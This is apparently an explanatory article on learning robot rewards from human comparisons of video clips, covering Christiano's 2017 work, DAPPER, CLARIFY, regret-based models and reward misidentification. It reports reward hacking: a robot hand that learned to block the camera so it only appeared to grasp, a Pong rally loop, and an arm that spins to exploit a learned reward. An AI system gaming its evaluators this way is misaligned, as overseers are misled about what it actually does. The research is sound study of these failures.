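Here b is how fast the torso rotates backwards, h is its height and s is its backward speed. The remaining term, p, is the sum of each of the three joints' commands multiplied by that joint's speed, so it is larger when the motors push in the direction the joints are already moving. No term measures the landing. Because b multiplies everything else, h and p add nothing to the reward unless the robot is rotating. With p at 2 and s at 0.5, a rotation of 5 radians per second gives 7.9 points per step at a height of 1.2 metres and 6.9 points at 0.5 metres.

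The robot learned to backflip from this formula, although OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on comparisons. This weakens one argument for the method. Christiano and colleagues had written that it was unclear how to design a reward for their new behaviours by hand, but a single line of arithmetic was enough for the backflip. The comparisons still saved about an hour and produced a better-looking flip, though OpenAI's researchers judged the looks by eye. The difference in looks is to be expected, because it is much harder to say in advance what will make a flip look good than to write a formula for rotation.

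### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time and retrained the robots. They used 700 scripted answers and five runs for each change, and reported the results as learning curves with few numbers. Since a program supplied every answer, we can learn much more from these experiments about the algorithm than about human judges.

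In one variation, the method performed poorly when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, because the reward model was not trained on comparisons of later movements. The clearest example comes from parallel experiments with Atari games, in which a policy for the table-tennis game Pong was trained only on early comparisons. Because the reward model had captured only part of the goal, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

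Performance also differed greatly when the clips were only one time step long. With 700 answers about such clips, the reward model learns from 1,400 time steps, compared with 21,000 to 84,000 when clips last 1.5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single steps. An answer about longer clips provides more information in total, though less per time step.

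The best clip length also depends on how long people take to judge a clip. People took a while to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Above a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range, so they chose clips of one to two seconds.

Two further changes concerned the ensemble of three reward models. In one, the program kept all three models but chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement between them. In the other, it trained a single reward model and also chose pairs at random, because one model provides no disagreement to measure. Comparing the single model with the full method therefore mixes two effects, and the version with three models and random pairs is the fairer baseline. Christiano and colleagues give no figures for either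 change, but random pairs worked better in some tasks, so choosing by disagreement has less support than collecting answers throughout training.

Christiano and colleagues also replaced comparisons with scores. The scripted judge reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, even though a score contains more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards vary so much in size. Suppose three clips have true totals of 5, 10 and −200. Predicting −180 for the last clip adds 400 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the first two, which puts them in the wrong order, adds only 50. Training then concentrates on the extreme clip, although the order of the other two may matter more once the robot has stopped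 falling over.

The researchers originally used comparisons because people's choices were more consistent than their scores, especially on the robot tasks. The scores in this test had no human inconsistency, but comparisons still worked better. In the Atari games, where the researchers kept only the sign of nearly all rewards, neither method was consistently better.

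## What can a viewer tell from a clip, and what stays hidden?

Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their 2017 tasks because viewers cannot see torques, so a reward that counted them would have modeled viewers' preferences poorly. They used the edited tasks for the scripted judge, the robots that learned from people and the robots that learned from the true reward.

Removing the torque penalty made the comparison fair, but it also allowed a robot to reach a top score while straining every motor. An Ant robot moving at one metre per second with every motor at full torque earns −2 per step under the standard formula and 2 without the penalty. The good results with 700 comparisons are therefore evidence about speed, height and posture, but they don't show that comparisons produce efficient or gentle control. Christiano and colleagues published no figures for the torques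 their trained robots used.

### Two torques, one movement

Suppose one hip motor applies a steady torque of 10 newton-metres, and another alternates evenly between 30 and −10. The average torque is 10 in both cases, but the average squared torque is 100 for the steady motor and (900 + 100) / 2 = 500 for the alternating one. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so the second motor produces about five times as much heat. A penalty on squared torque would also be five times as large.

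Whether a viewer can see the difference depends on how fast the torque alternates. The alternating torque departs from the steady one by 20 newton-metres in each direction. If the leg has a moment of inertia of 0.2 kg m², that is enough to accelerate it by 100 radians per second squared, first one way and then the other. When the torque switches every h seconds, the leg swings back and forth through 100 × h² / 4 radians:

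| Time between switches | Swing at the hip | Movement of a foot half a metre away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 seconds | 0.009 degrees | 0.08 mm |
| 0.02 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 5 mm |
| 0.05 seconds | 3.6 degrees | 31 mm |

A limb's inertia can hide more wasted effort when the control loop runs faster. The first row matches ANYmal's joint loop, which runs 400 times a second. Its 0.08 mm tremor is too small to see, and a video with 30 frames a second would also miss most of the switches. In the last row, which matches the interval between Ant's commands, the leg visibly shakes.

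The reward model receives the robot's commands as input, so it could learn to penalise large torques if the judges' choices depended on them. But a viewer who sees two identical movements will follow the 2017 instructions and click "tie". That answer trains the model to predict the same total reward for the wasteful clip as for the gentle one. Clicking "can't tell" would do no harm, because the program discards those pairs, but the viewer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

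### Forces, margins and camera angles

Contact force is hard to see in a clip. A simulated foot doesn't flatten when it hits the ground, and there is no sound, so a heavy landing can look like a light one. Motor heat builds up over minutes, so a clip of a second or two is too short to show it. Safety margins can also stay hidden, because two robots may walk identically on flat ground even if a light push would topple only one of them.

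A viewer can see how fast a robot walks but not what speed the operator commanded. A robot that walks at 0.6 metres per second has done well if the operator asked for 0.6 and badly if the operator asked for 1.0. One partial solution is to compare clips recorded under the same conditions. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips that share the same start, goal and obstacles. Clips could also share a speed command, although the viewer would still need to know what it was.

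Christiano and colleagues narrowed the evidence further in their 2017 experiments by telling judges, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A robot that is tipping over as the clip ends therefore counts as upright. The rule is sensible because guesses about the next second would vary between judges, and other clips will show the fall. In the pendulum task, where the pole sometimes left the screen, judges were told to prefer a visible pole that hadn't fallen to one they couldn't see. The policy therefore also learned to keep the pole in view, which was harmless there but was a requirement of the camera, not the task.

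The camera angle caused a more serious problem in an experiment that OpenAI described the same year. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be grasping the object, because the judges saw a flat picture from a single angle. Once the judges had approved such clips, the reward model gave this position a high reward, so learning the harder task of closing the fingers around the object would not have earned the policy more. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning tries many positions and keeps the ones that score well.

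Judges had trouble estimating depth, so OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene, and they report that this dealt with the problem. They give no figures, and the lines only helped with the one ambiguity that somebody had noticed. A side view of a walking robot similarly hides sideways drift, and the near legs can cover a far leg that drags.

### How different two walks have to be

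Even if everything that matters is on the screen, a person may be unable to choose between two clips. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) compared 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots at each of several differences in hidden reward. Their choices agreed with the hidden reward less often as the difference shrank. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let people skip pairs and found that with smaller differences, they skipped more often and made more mistakes when they did answer.

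Some mistakes in these tests can occur even when the judge sees both clips perfectly. As with Ant in 2017, the instructions for the two-legged walker in *S-EPOA* put upright posture before speed, so a judge who follows them can disagree with the hidden reward.

Kadokawa and colleagues studied this question in simulation with ANYmal, a quadruped with twelve joints. They trained 25 policies that walked with different postures, using five body heights from 29 to 61 cm and five body tilts from −8 to 8 degrees. Five people judged 105 pairs of these policies. The screen showed the two candidates below a reference video of a robot with the wanted posture, level and 45 cm high. The participants could choose the left video, the right video or "Can't decide". They were told to ignore the gait and consider both height and tilt, but could decide which mattered more. An answer took about seven seconds.

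To measure how hard each pair was, Kadokawa and colleagues first defined a posture error for each robot:

error = (1/√n) × (sum over the n features of |actual value − target value|)

Here n is 2, for height and tilt. Both features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, height from a range of 25 to 65 cm and tilt from a range of −10 to 10 degrees. The discriminability score of a pair is the absolute difference between the two errors.

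A level robot 53 cm high is 8 cm too tall, which is 0.2 of the range, so its error is 0.2 / √2 = 0.14. A robot 61 cm high with a tilt of 8 degrees is off by 0.4 on each feature, so its error is 0.8 / √2 = 0.57. The score for this pair is 0.42, and the first robot is clearly closer to the reference. A level robot 37 cm high is clearly shorter than the 53 cm robot, but both are 8 cm from the reference height, so the score for that pair is 0 and neither robot is better. Discriminability thus measures how easily a judge can tell which robot is *better*.

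When the score was low, the participants couldn't decide in about 60 per cent of cases. Above 0.4, all five could decide every time. When they did choose, they were right in more than 80 per cent of cases at every level, even when the difference was small, and they were always right above 0.3.

A score of 0.4 is a large difference, however. If each policy walked exactly as intended, the highest score for any pair of the 25 policies was 0.57, and only 28 of the 300 pairs scored above 0.4. Another 68 scored zero. These people also had an unusually easy job, because they had a picture of the right answer and only two features to compare. A judge who has to imagine a good walk, and weigh its rhythm, smoothness and speed as well as its posture, will probably need even larger differences. But five people are too few to say where the threshold lies for viewers in general.

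### Training robots to be easier to compare

Kadokawa and colleagues built a training method, DAPPER, around this measure and published it in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* in April 2026. They believe it is the first use of preference-based reinforcement learning for quadruped locomotion, which is true only if simulated four-legged bodies such as Ant don't count.

In the usual procedure, both clips in a pair come from a single policy that changes a little at a time. The clips tend to look alike, so many pairs are hard to judge. Old behavior also persists after the reward model changes, because each version of the policy starts from the last one. If a robot has learned to walk too high, the judge may only ever see walks that are too high.

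DAPPER instead trains a new policy from scratch every time the reward model changes, and keeps the old ones. Each round has the same steps:

1. A new policy with random settings trains until its reward levels off.
2. The program pairs the new policy with earlier ones, and the judge answers ten questions.
3. The reward model learns from the answers that express a preference.
4. A further network, the discriminator, learns from all the answers to predict whether a judge will be able to choose between two given policies.

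The discriminator then contributes to the reward for the next policy:

reward = 0.4 × (predicted preference) + 0.6 × (predicted discriminability from earlier policies)

The formula gives more weight to how easily a policy can be told apart from its predecessors than to how good it is. This pushes the policy towards postures that the judge hasn't yet seen. Without the second term, which rewards being different, a new policy trained from scratch might still end up with much the same posture as the old one.

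Kadokawa and colleagues also use the discriminator to choose which earlier policy to show, with a probability proportional to exp(α × predicted discriminability). They set α to 0.001. If the prediction runs from 0 to 1, the policy predicted to be easiest to tell apart is at most 0.1 per cent more likely to appear than the hardest, so the choice is practically random. When they tried larger values, judges could decide more of the pairs, but the same few policies kept appearing and the reward model learned less from the answers. DAPPER's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from how it trains policies rather than how it selects pairs.

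In the learning experiments, Kadokawa and colleagues compared DAPPER with three methods that use a single policy: the 2017 approach; SURF, which adds automatic answers when the reward model is already confident; and PEBBLE, which has the robot explore widely before the first question. Each method had up to 2,000 questions to reach a posture error below 0.02, which corresponds to about 1.1 cm of height or 0.6 degrees of tilt.

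DAPPER needed the fewest questions, several hundred, which Kadokawa and colleagues estimate is about a tenth of what the other methods needed. The gap was widest when the judge could only decide pairs that scored above 0.4. At that threshold, none of the single-policy methods reached the goal, and DAPPER without its discriminability reward needed more than three times as many questions as the full version. At higher thresholds, DAPPER eventually failed too. It still beat the 2017 approach at a threshold of zero, where the judge could decide every pair, so part of its advantage comes from exploring more rather than from what judges can see.

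*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) addresses a similar problem, that preference learning often settles too early on a mediocre policy, and also uses a population of policies to explore.

Because each policy is trained from scratch, a round takes 13 to 14 minutes on one graphics card. The ten answers take about 70 seconds of that. The 2017 approach can update its policy with a tenth as many training steps per round, but it needed so many more rounds that it took about twice as long overall.

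### What taught the quadruped to walk

In the learning experiments that compared DAPPER with the other methods, a scripted judge answered every question, not the people in the human study. It computed the two posture errors, marked the pair undecidable if they differed by less than a threshold, and otherwise always picked the smaller error. The thresholds (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) came from the study's five participants. But near the threshold some participants chose wrongly, while the script switched abruptly from giving no answer to always being right.

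The reward model's task was also easier than in the 2017 experiments, because its inputs were the features that the scripted judge used, such as body height and tilt. Kadokawa and colleagues had already selected these features, so the model didn't have to learn from raw joint readings that posture mattered. They say that the method depends on how well somebody chooses the features.

Most of the walking came from hand-written constraints:

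| Quantity | Target | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1 metre per second | 0.2 |
| Sideways speed | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 0 degrees | 10 |
| Collisions of the body and legs | 0 | 0 |

For each quantity, the robot could be outside the limits for at most 10 of the 128 steps in an episode. A robot that satisfies all four constraints already travels forwards in a nearly straight line without hitting anything, so in the main comparison the answers only had to teach it how high and how level to hold its body. Kadokawa and colleagues argue for this division because speed and safety are easy to write down while style is not, and because the constraints rule out wild movements that would be hard to judge. That is a good reason to build a robot this way, but it also means that the comparisons refined a walk that the constraints had largely determined.

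In two harder tasks, the scripted judge also considered how long each foot-contact cycle lasts and how the legs are timed relative to one another. With four or six features instead of two, the robot generally needed more questions, and in the six-feature task the earlier methods found very few pairs that the judge could decide between. Neither energy use nor smoothness was among the features, and Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that their six features may miss both.

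Finally, Kadokawa and colleagues ran a policy on a real ANYmal. The policy had learned a low crawl, with the body 30 cm off the ground, in a simulator that randomly varied the sensor noise and the robot's physical properties so that the policy wouldn't depend on exact values. It worked on the hardware without further tuning. They took the transfer procedure from earlier work, and they show the result in photographs and a video, without measurements of posture, torque or falls. The demonstration shows that a policy shaped by answers of this kind can work on a real robot, but not how people would rate the crawl or how hard the motors were working.

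### Are the closest pairs the most informative?

The usual way to choose pairs of clips, by disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, seems to guarantee difficult questions because it tends to pick near-ties. Mu and colleagues offer a proof of this tendency in *S-EPOA*. They assume that every model estimates each clip's true total reward with a random error of the same typical size. The models' predictions then vary most for the closest pairs, so those are picked first. If the typical error is 2 points, their approximation gives a variance between predictions of 0.127 for two equally good clips, 0.101 when one is really 2 points better, and 0.024 when it is 6 points better.

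This argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal errors. Reward models make larger errors on movements that are new to them, so their predictions may also differ widely on a pair in which one clip is obviously better. A person can judge such a pair immediately, and the models learn a lot from the answer.

A pair of clips is less informative if people often can't choose between them. The three predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 discussed earlier gave an expected gain of 0.35 bits. If people can't choose between the clips in such a pair 60 per cent of the time, and the program discards those cases, the expected gain falls to 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 bits. A pair with an expected gain of only 0.2 bits is then the better question if everyone can answer it.

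In practice, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree does select many that are too close to tell apart. Mu and colleagues found that a scripted judge that treated similar runs as equal could distinguish only 24 per cent of the selected pairs for a running two-legged walker. Their method, S-EPOA, first trains the robot without any reward to move in many distinct ways, called skills. It then favours pairs from skills that are far apart in estimated quality and that the reward models are uncertain about. This raised the share to 46 per cent for the walker, but only from 25 to 29 per cent for a running four-legged robot, so the method helped least on the kind of body that resembles ANYmal.

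CLARIFY works from the skipped questions. It trains a network to place each clip at a point in an abstract space, so that clips people could rank lie far apart and clips they skipped lie close together. New pairs then come mostly from distances at which earlier pairs were clear. Mu and colleagues tested this with people on the two-legged walker, with 100 answers per run and three runs per method:

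| | Pairs chosen by disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs people could decide | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the hidden reward | 67% | 87% |
| Final score of the policy | 266 | 421 |

The samples are small, and a policy trained on the true reward from the same recorded movement scored about 830. Still, the people made far fewer errors and the policy was better. Most such methods have not shown this much with human judges.

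Picking only the clearest pairs would be a mistake. When Mu and colleagues tried that with a scripted judge on two robot-arm tasks, the success rate fell from 78 to 61 per cent on one and from 68 to 49 per cent on the other. They think the pairs had become too similar to one another for the reward model to learn much from them. Kadokawa and colleagues found the same when they raised α.

Robots can also learn a precise posture without a judge who can decide near-ties. DAPPER's robots ended up within 0.02 of the target posture even though the scripted judge could not decide pairs that were 0.2 to 0.4 apart. A nearly perfect robot clearly beat many poor ones, and the reward model probably filled in the values between them because it gives similar postures similar rewards. Filling in those values is easier with two well-chosen features than with a hundred raw sensor readings, which leave more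 room for error between examples.

### Making hidden quantities count

Choosing pairs of clips that differ more clearly helps with differences that people can nearly see. It doesn't help with torque, because the robot that looks much better to a viewer can still be overheating its motors.

The most direct remedy is to put the torque penalty back by hand:

reward = r̂ − λ × (sum of squared torques)

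Here r̂ is the reward learned from comparisons and λ sets the size of the effort penalty. With λ at 0.001, the penalty per step is 0.1 for the steady torque of 10 and 0.5 for the alternating one, so reinforcement learning will produce the steady one whenever the two movements look the same. This case is easy because the gentler robot looks just as good, so viewers don't need to detect the difference in torque.

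Choosing λ, the weight on effort, is harder when a better-looking walk takes more torque. λ then sets how much effort a better look is worth, and the comparisons can't help designers choose it because the judges never saw the effort. The scale of the learned reward also shifts during training. Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a standard deviation of one. Suppose the raw rewards have a standard deviation of 4 early on, when some robots walk and others fall, and of 1 later, when all of them walk. After rescaling, the same improvement in the walk counts four times as much later as it did early on. A fixed λ has a quarter of its earlier influence, so designers would have to adjust it during training.

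A constraint avoids the need to weigh torque against the learned reward. The designers set a torque limit, which they can often take from the motor's specifications, and its meaning doesn't change when the learned reward does. But a constraint gives a robot just within the limit no incentive to use less torque, and it may not distinguish small violations from large ones. Kadokawa and colleagues' scheme counts each step as either inside or outside the limits. Applied to torque with a limit of 30 newton-metres, it would treat 31 and 300 as the same violation, and it would allow ten steps at 300.

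Both remedies work without the judges. An overlay gives the judges more to go on, as the white lines did for depth. A program could draw a bar for motor effort next to each robot, colour a foot by the force on it, or print the commanded speed above the actual one. All of these numbers are available in a simulator. The viewer could then decide that a slightly stiffer walk is worth a large saving in effort, which is the trade-off that λ otherwise settles. If viewers just choose the shorter bar every time, though, a program could do the same and the comparison adds nothing. More bars also mean more to read in the few seconds an answer takes. (Some judges have other information to begin with: people can feel the gait of an exoskeleton they are wearing, and a language model can read the torques as numbers.)

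Making a single choice between clips also forces the viewer to combine everything into one judgment. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this as a source of ambiguous answers in long tasks. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants had to make a simpler judgment of this kind whenever one robot had the better height and the other the better tilt. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people also record the reason for their choice, and the reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reason. People can only give reasons based on what they can see, so "uses less effort" could be one of them only if an overlay on the screen showed effort.

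A "can't tell" button adds almost no work and keeps guesses out of the data, as long as the program records it separately from a tie. Christiano and colleagues kept the two separate. Kadokawa and colleagues used one label for both, but they left those answers out of the reward model's training and used them to train the discriminator instead. Judges also need to feel free to use the button. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues asked them to press it only when they were truly confused, which yields more answers per hour but probably more guesses. The button also works only when judges realize they are unsure. The people who watched the robot hand had no doubts, because what they saw looked like a grasp.

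## Why can a reward model that predicts people's choices still teach the wrong movement?

Even when judges can see everything that matters and answer carefully, a reward model may predict nearly all of their choices and still train a robot to move badly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward model to comparisons of a simulated arm's attempts to reach a target. The model ranked 96.6 per cent of new pairs correctly. But the arm trained with it folded up and spun, and the model scored the spinning far above a successful reach.

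That failure came from what the network had learned. Others start earlier, in the formula that turns rewards into predicted choices.

### Summed reward and regret

The standard formula assumes that judges compare summed rewards. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how much the robot lost by not acting as well as it could have. They call this loss regret. If a command in a given state always has the same result, the regret of a clip is

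regret = V*(start) − [reward earned in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the best achievable value of a state, meaning the total reward that an ideal policy could still collect from there. A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero. To predict a choice, the program puts the negative of the regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the summed reward.

Clip A might show a robot that runs fast and ends badly off balance, while clip B shows one that starts off balance and steadies itself.

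| | Best achievable value at the start | Reward earned | Best achievable value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (running) | 20 | 10 | 6 | 20 − (10 + 6) = 4 |
| Clip B (recovery) | 12 | 3 | 8.5 | 12 − (3 + 8.5) = 0.5 |

Clip A earns 7 points more, so a judge who compares summed reward picks it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the judge compares regret instead, clip B is picked 97 per cent of the time, because the recovering robot in clip B fell only half a point short of the best it could have done, while the running robot in clip A fell 4 points short.

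Knox and colleagues illustrate the conflict with clips of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, and the other avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clip, so the first car has the higher total reward, but they suspect that most readers will prefer the second. The 2017 instruction to judge only events in the clip pushes people towards choosing by summed reward instead.

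If judges choose by regret and the program fits summed rewards, it learns that recovering is worth more than running. This need not do any harm. Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that the fitted numbers would ideally measure how good each command is, so the commands that cause a stumble would score badly enough to cancel any gain from the recovery. But the judges can only mark those commands down if they see them. If most clips begin with the robot already off balance, the robot could earn reward by repeatedly wobbling and catching itself.

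### What people's choices showed

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people's choices about a delivery van moving around a ten-by-ten grid. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, first learned what each event was worth in dollars and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

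The average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means that a coin toss gives a person's actual answer a probability of 50 per cent, while summed reward typically gives it 54 per cent and regret 57 per cent. Regret describes these people better than summed reward does, but neither model describes them well. A second test also supports regret. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the van that had improved its position more by the end of the clip.

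The choice of model mattered most when answers were scarce. Both models always led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but with roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, which produced policies worse than random driving without them. Part of this weakness may not carry over to the 2017 robots, whose runs all had the same length. Deliveries can end early, so adding a constant to every reward changes which commands are best. The summed-reward model leaves this constant undetermined, but the regret model avoids the problem because its predicted choices depend on which commands are best.

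A van on a map is also much easier to judge than a robot on legs. The participants could see the destination and knew how the van moved, although Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to work out. Somebody who watches Hopper lean forward has to guess whether its motors are strong enough to bring it back upright. *SP3O* (2026) objects that regret requires the judge to understand how the environment responds to every command. It proposes a model between the two that accounts for what a command leads to but assumes less about the judge.

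Luck can also give a bad decision a good result, as when a robot leaps wildly and happens to land on its feet. The full form of regret penalizes the leap, but a viewer who sees only the safe landing may not.

Regret is also harder to fit than summed reward. It depends on the best achievable values under the reward function, so each time the program adjusts the reward model, the regret of every clip changes. Computing it exactly would mean finding a new best policy each time. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a set of policies in advance and estimated the best achievable value from whichever policy did best under the current reward. Their method assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes an alternative, contrastive preference learning, which avoids the repeated calculation by training a policy directly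 on people's choices. It also notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler.

### When the past changes what a moment is worth

A reward model that scores each time step separately is poorly suited to judging rhythm. The sensor readings when a foot lands may be the same whether the stride before it took 0.3 seconds or 0.5, and in that case the model gives both landings the same reward. A judge who has watched the whole clip can see from the uneven strides that the robot is limping.

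Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave the reward model a memory. They built it from a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which can relate each item in a sequence to the others. The reward at each time step depends on everything in the clip up to that point. A second output, the importance weight, depends on the whole clip and determines how much each moment counts. The score of a clip is

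score = w_1 r̂_1 + w_2 r̂_2 + … + w_k r̂_k

where r̂_t is the reward at step t, w_t is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The scores then go into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the summed rewards.

Suppose a robot starts fast and then stumbles in a clip of four moments, with rewards of 3, 3, 3 and −2. In another clip, a robot walks steadily and gets 1.5 at each of four moments. The totals are 7 and 6, which favours the fast start. If the stumble gets a weight of 0.4 and the three moments before it get 0.2 each, the first clip scores 1.0 and the steady walk 1.5. The weighted model can therefore describe a judge who rates a whole clip poorly because of one bad moment.

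However, Kim and colleagues don't use the weights to train the policy. Reinforcement learning receives only the rewards r̂_t, and in this example their sum is still higher for the robot that stumbles. The model would predict the judge's choice correctly but teach the robot the movement the judge rejected. Fitting might avoid this by giving the stumble a much lower reward instead of a higher weight, but the judge's answers constrain only the weighted score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

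### What the Preference Transformer learned from people

Kim and colleagues answered the questions themselves, and describe their familiarity with the robots as a way to get cleaner data. They compared three-second clips and followed written criteria:

| Robot | What to prefer | What counts against a clip even if the robot got further |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Moves as far right as possible with little energy | Landing unsteadily |
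| Walker | Moves as far right as possible with little energy | Being about to fall, slipping, or walking on one leg |
| Ant in a maze | Reaches the goal quickly without wandering or falling | Having fallen, hovering, or moving away from the goal |

If two clips were nearly tied, the judges chose the robot that had moved further. They couldn't see energy use directly. The criteria also require judges to look ahead, since a walker that is "about to fall" has not fallen yet, and an ant moving away from the goal may still be closer to it than its rival. Looking ahead brings the answers closer to regret than the 2017 instructions did, so a better fit to these answers would not be evidence of the effect of history alone.

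The policies learned offline, using only existing recordings of the robots. Kim and colleagues collected 100 or 500 answers for each set of Hopper or Walker recordings and 100 or 1,000 for each set of maze recordings. A score of 0 matches random movement, and 100 matches an expert policy. Each result is an average of eight runs.

| Recordings | True reward | One-step reward model | Preference Transformer |
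|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, during training | 83.1 | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| Hopper, half from an expert | 73.6 | 57.8 | 69.0 |
| Walker, during training | 73.1 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Walker, half from an expert | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.1 |
| Ant in a maze, average of four sets | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |

Memory made almost no difference on Walker. Most of its advantage in locomotion comes from a single set of Hopper recordings, on which the one-step model's results varied widely from run to run. The maze results are more consistent, but they mainly test whether Ant can find its way, because the recordings came from a trained policy and already contained competent walking.

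Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted judge that added up the true reward of each step, so nothing in its choices depended on history. On Hopper and Walker, the two models scored about the same, 79.6 and 80.1, which fits the idea that a one-step model misses something in people's judgments. In the mazes, though, the Preference Transformer still scored 50.0 against the one-step model's 26.3, nearly as large a gap as with people. At least part of its success there therefore comes from the network rather than from the way people judge. Kim and colleagues think the network uses the past to produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

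They also trained Hopper to do a double backflip, this time with new trials in the simulator. The training used 300 answers, collected in three rounds of 100. A robot trained with a one-step reward model failed to learn the move. A single flip and the first half of a double flip can look the same at a given moment, so the task suits a reward model that remembers earlier steps. The evidence is a set of videos, without a success rate.

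If the reward depends on earlier steps, the policy may need memory too. For example, a robot without memory cannot learn to stop after its second rotation if its sensors don't show how many times it has turned. In their offline tests, Kim and colleagues gave the policy the previous step's predicted reward as a simple form of memory. Scores fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 on Hopper and Walker, possibly because Kim and colleagues kept learning settings designed for policies without memory.

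### Features that only accompany good movement

Tien and colleagues studied reward models trained on plenty of comparisons. A program made each comparison by adding up a known reward for each run, exactly as the reward model assumed. To get runs of varying quality, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its commands with random ones. They trained the reward model on all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 such runs and tested it on pairs from 60 other runs.

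| Task | New pairs in the right order | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaches a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Arm feeds a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Arm scratches an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning had found movements that the learned reward model scored highly by having each reward model score both policies. It had, because the learned model gave the spinning arm 45.0 and the arm that usually reached its target only 3.4. They use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that does well on test pairs but produces a bad policy when the robot maximises it.

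The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let x be the distance in centimetres from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. If only this distance mattered, a correct reward would be −|x|, and the network learned something closer to −x. The two are identical while the spoon stays in front, as it did in most of the runs; at 20 cm, for example, both give −20. But 15 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −15 and the learned one is +15, so the robot moves the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

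In the reaching task, the arm's speed correlated slightly with reward in the recorded runs. The network gave speed a small positive weight, which hardly affected the ranking of those runs. But spinning raises the speed far beyond anything in the data, so the speed term dominates the predicted reward. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the true quality of the movement falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

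A similar problem can arise with a walking robot. Suppose that the faster robots in the clips also lean further forward, up to about ten degrees. A reward for leaning would then predict the judges' choices nearly as well as a reward for speed. The policy could learn to lean at 40 degrees, a posture that appeared in none of the clips the judges compared.

The evidence from robots with legs is weaker. In Tien and colleagues' tests on Half-Cheetah, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest training set, which had 780 pairs. That reward model scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and the better policy at 1,101, although their true scores were 1,627 and 3,447. With 7,140 pairs, the model scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it clearly preferred the better policy. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task being simple, since the true reward depends almost entirely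 on forward speed, which the model receives as an input. The 780 pairs also came from only 40 runs, so they probably covered less variety than the 700 pairs of fresh clips used to train the robots in 2017. *MAPL* (2026) found that rewards from LAPP, a method that uses a language model as judge, could not by themselves train useful policies for legged robots, though this result doesn't show why.

### What the reward model needs to know

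Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved how well the arm reached. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

Missing inputs caused larger failures. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, the success rate in feeding dropped from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without any information about the food, so a reward model may need inputs that the policy can do without. For a legged robot, judges might notice on video that a foot slips, while the reward model receives only joint angles and speeds. It would then have to predict their choices from whatever differences in those angles and speeds tend to accompany slipping.

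Scratching failed even though the reward model had all the necessary inputs, because success depends on a combination of contact, force and movement since the previous contact. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. Kadokawa and colleagues gave their quadruped's reward model similar help by choosing body height and tilt as its inputs.

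### Why a good test score is not enough

Testing a reward model on held-back comparisons can reveal that it has memorised its training answers. But the held-back clips come from the same collection as the training clips, so a feature that accompanies good movement in one set will also accompany it in the other.

Accuracy is also an average over many comparisons, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize predicted reward. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible gaits, and the reward model ranks 990 of them perfectly but puts ten terrible ones at the top. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs include one of the ten, so the model gets at least 98 per cent of pairs right. The policy will still learn one of the ten, because they have the highest predicted reward.

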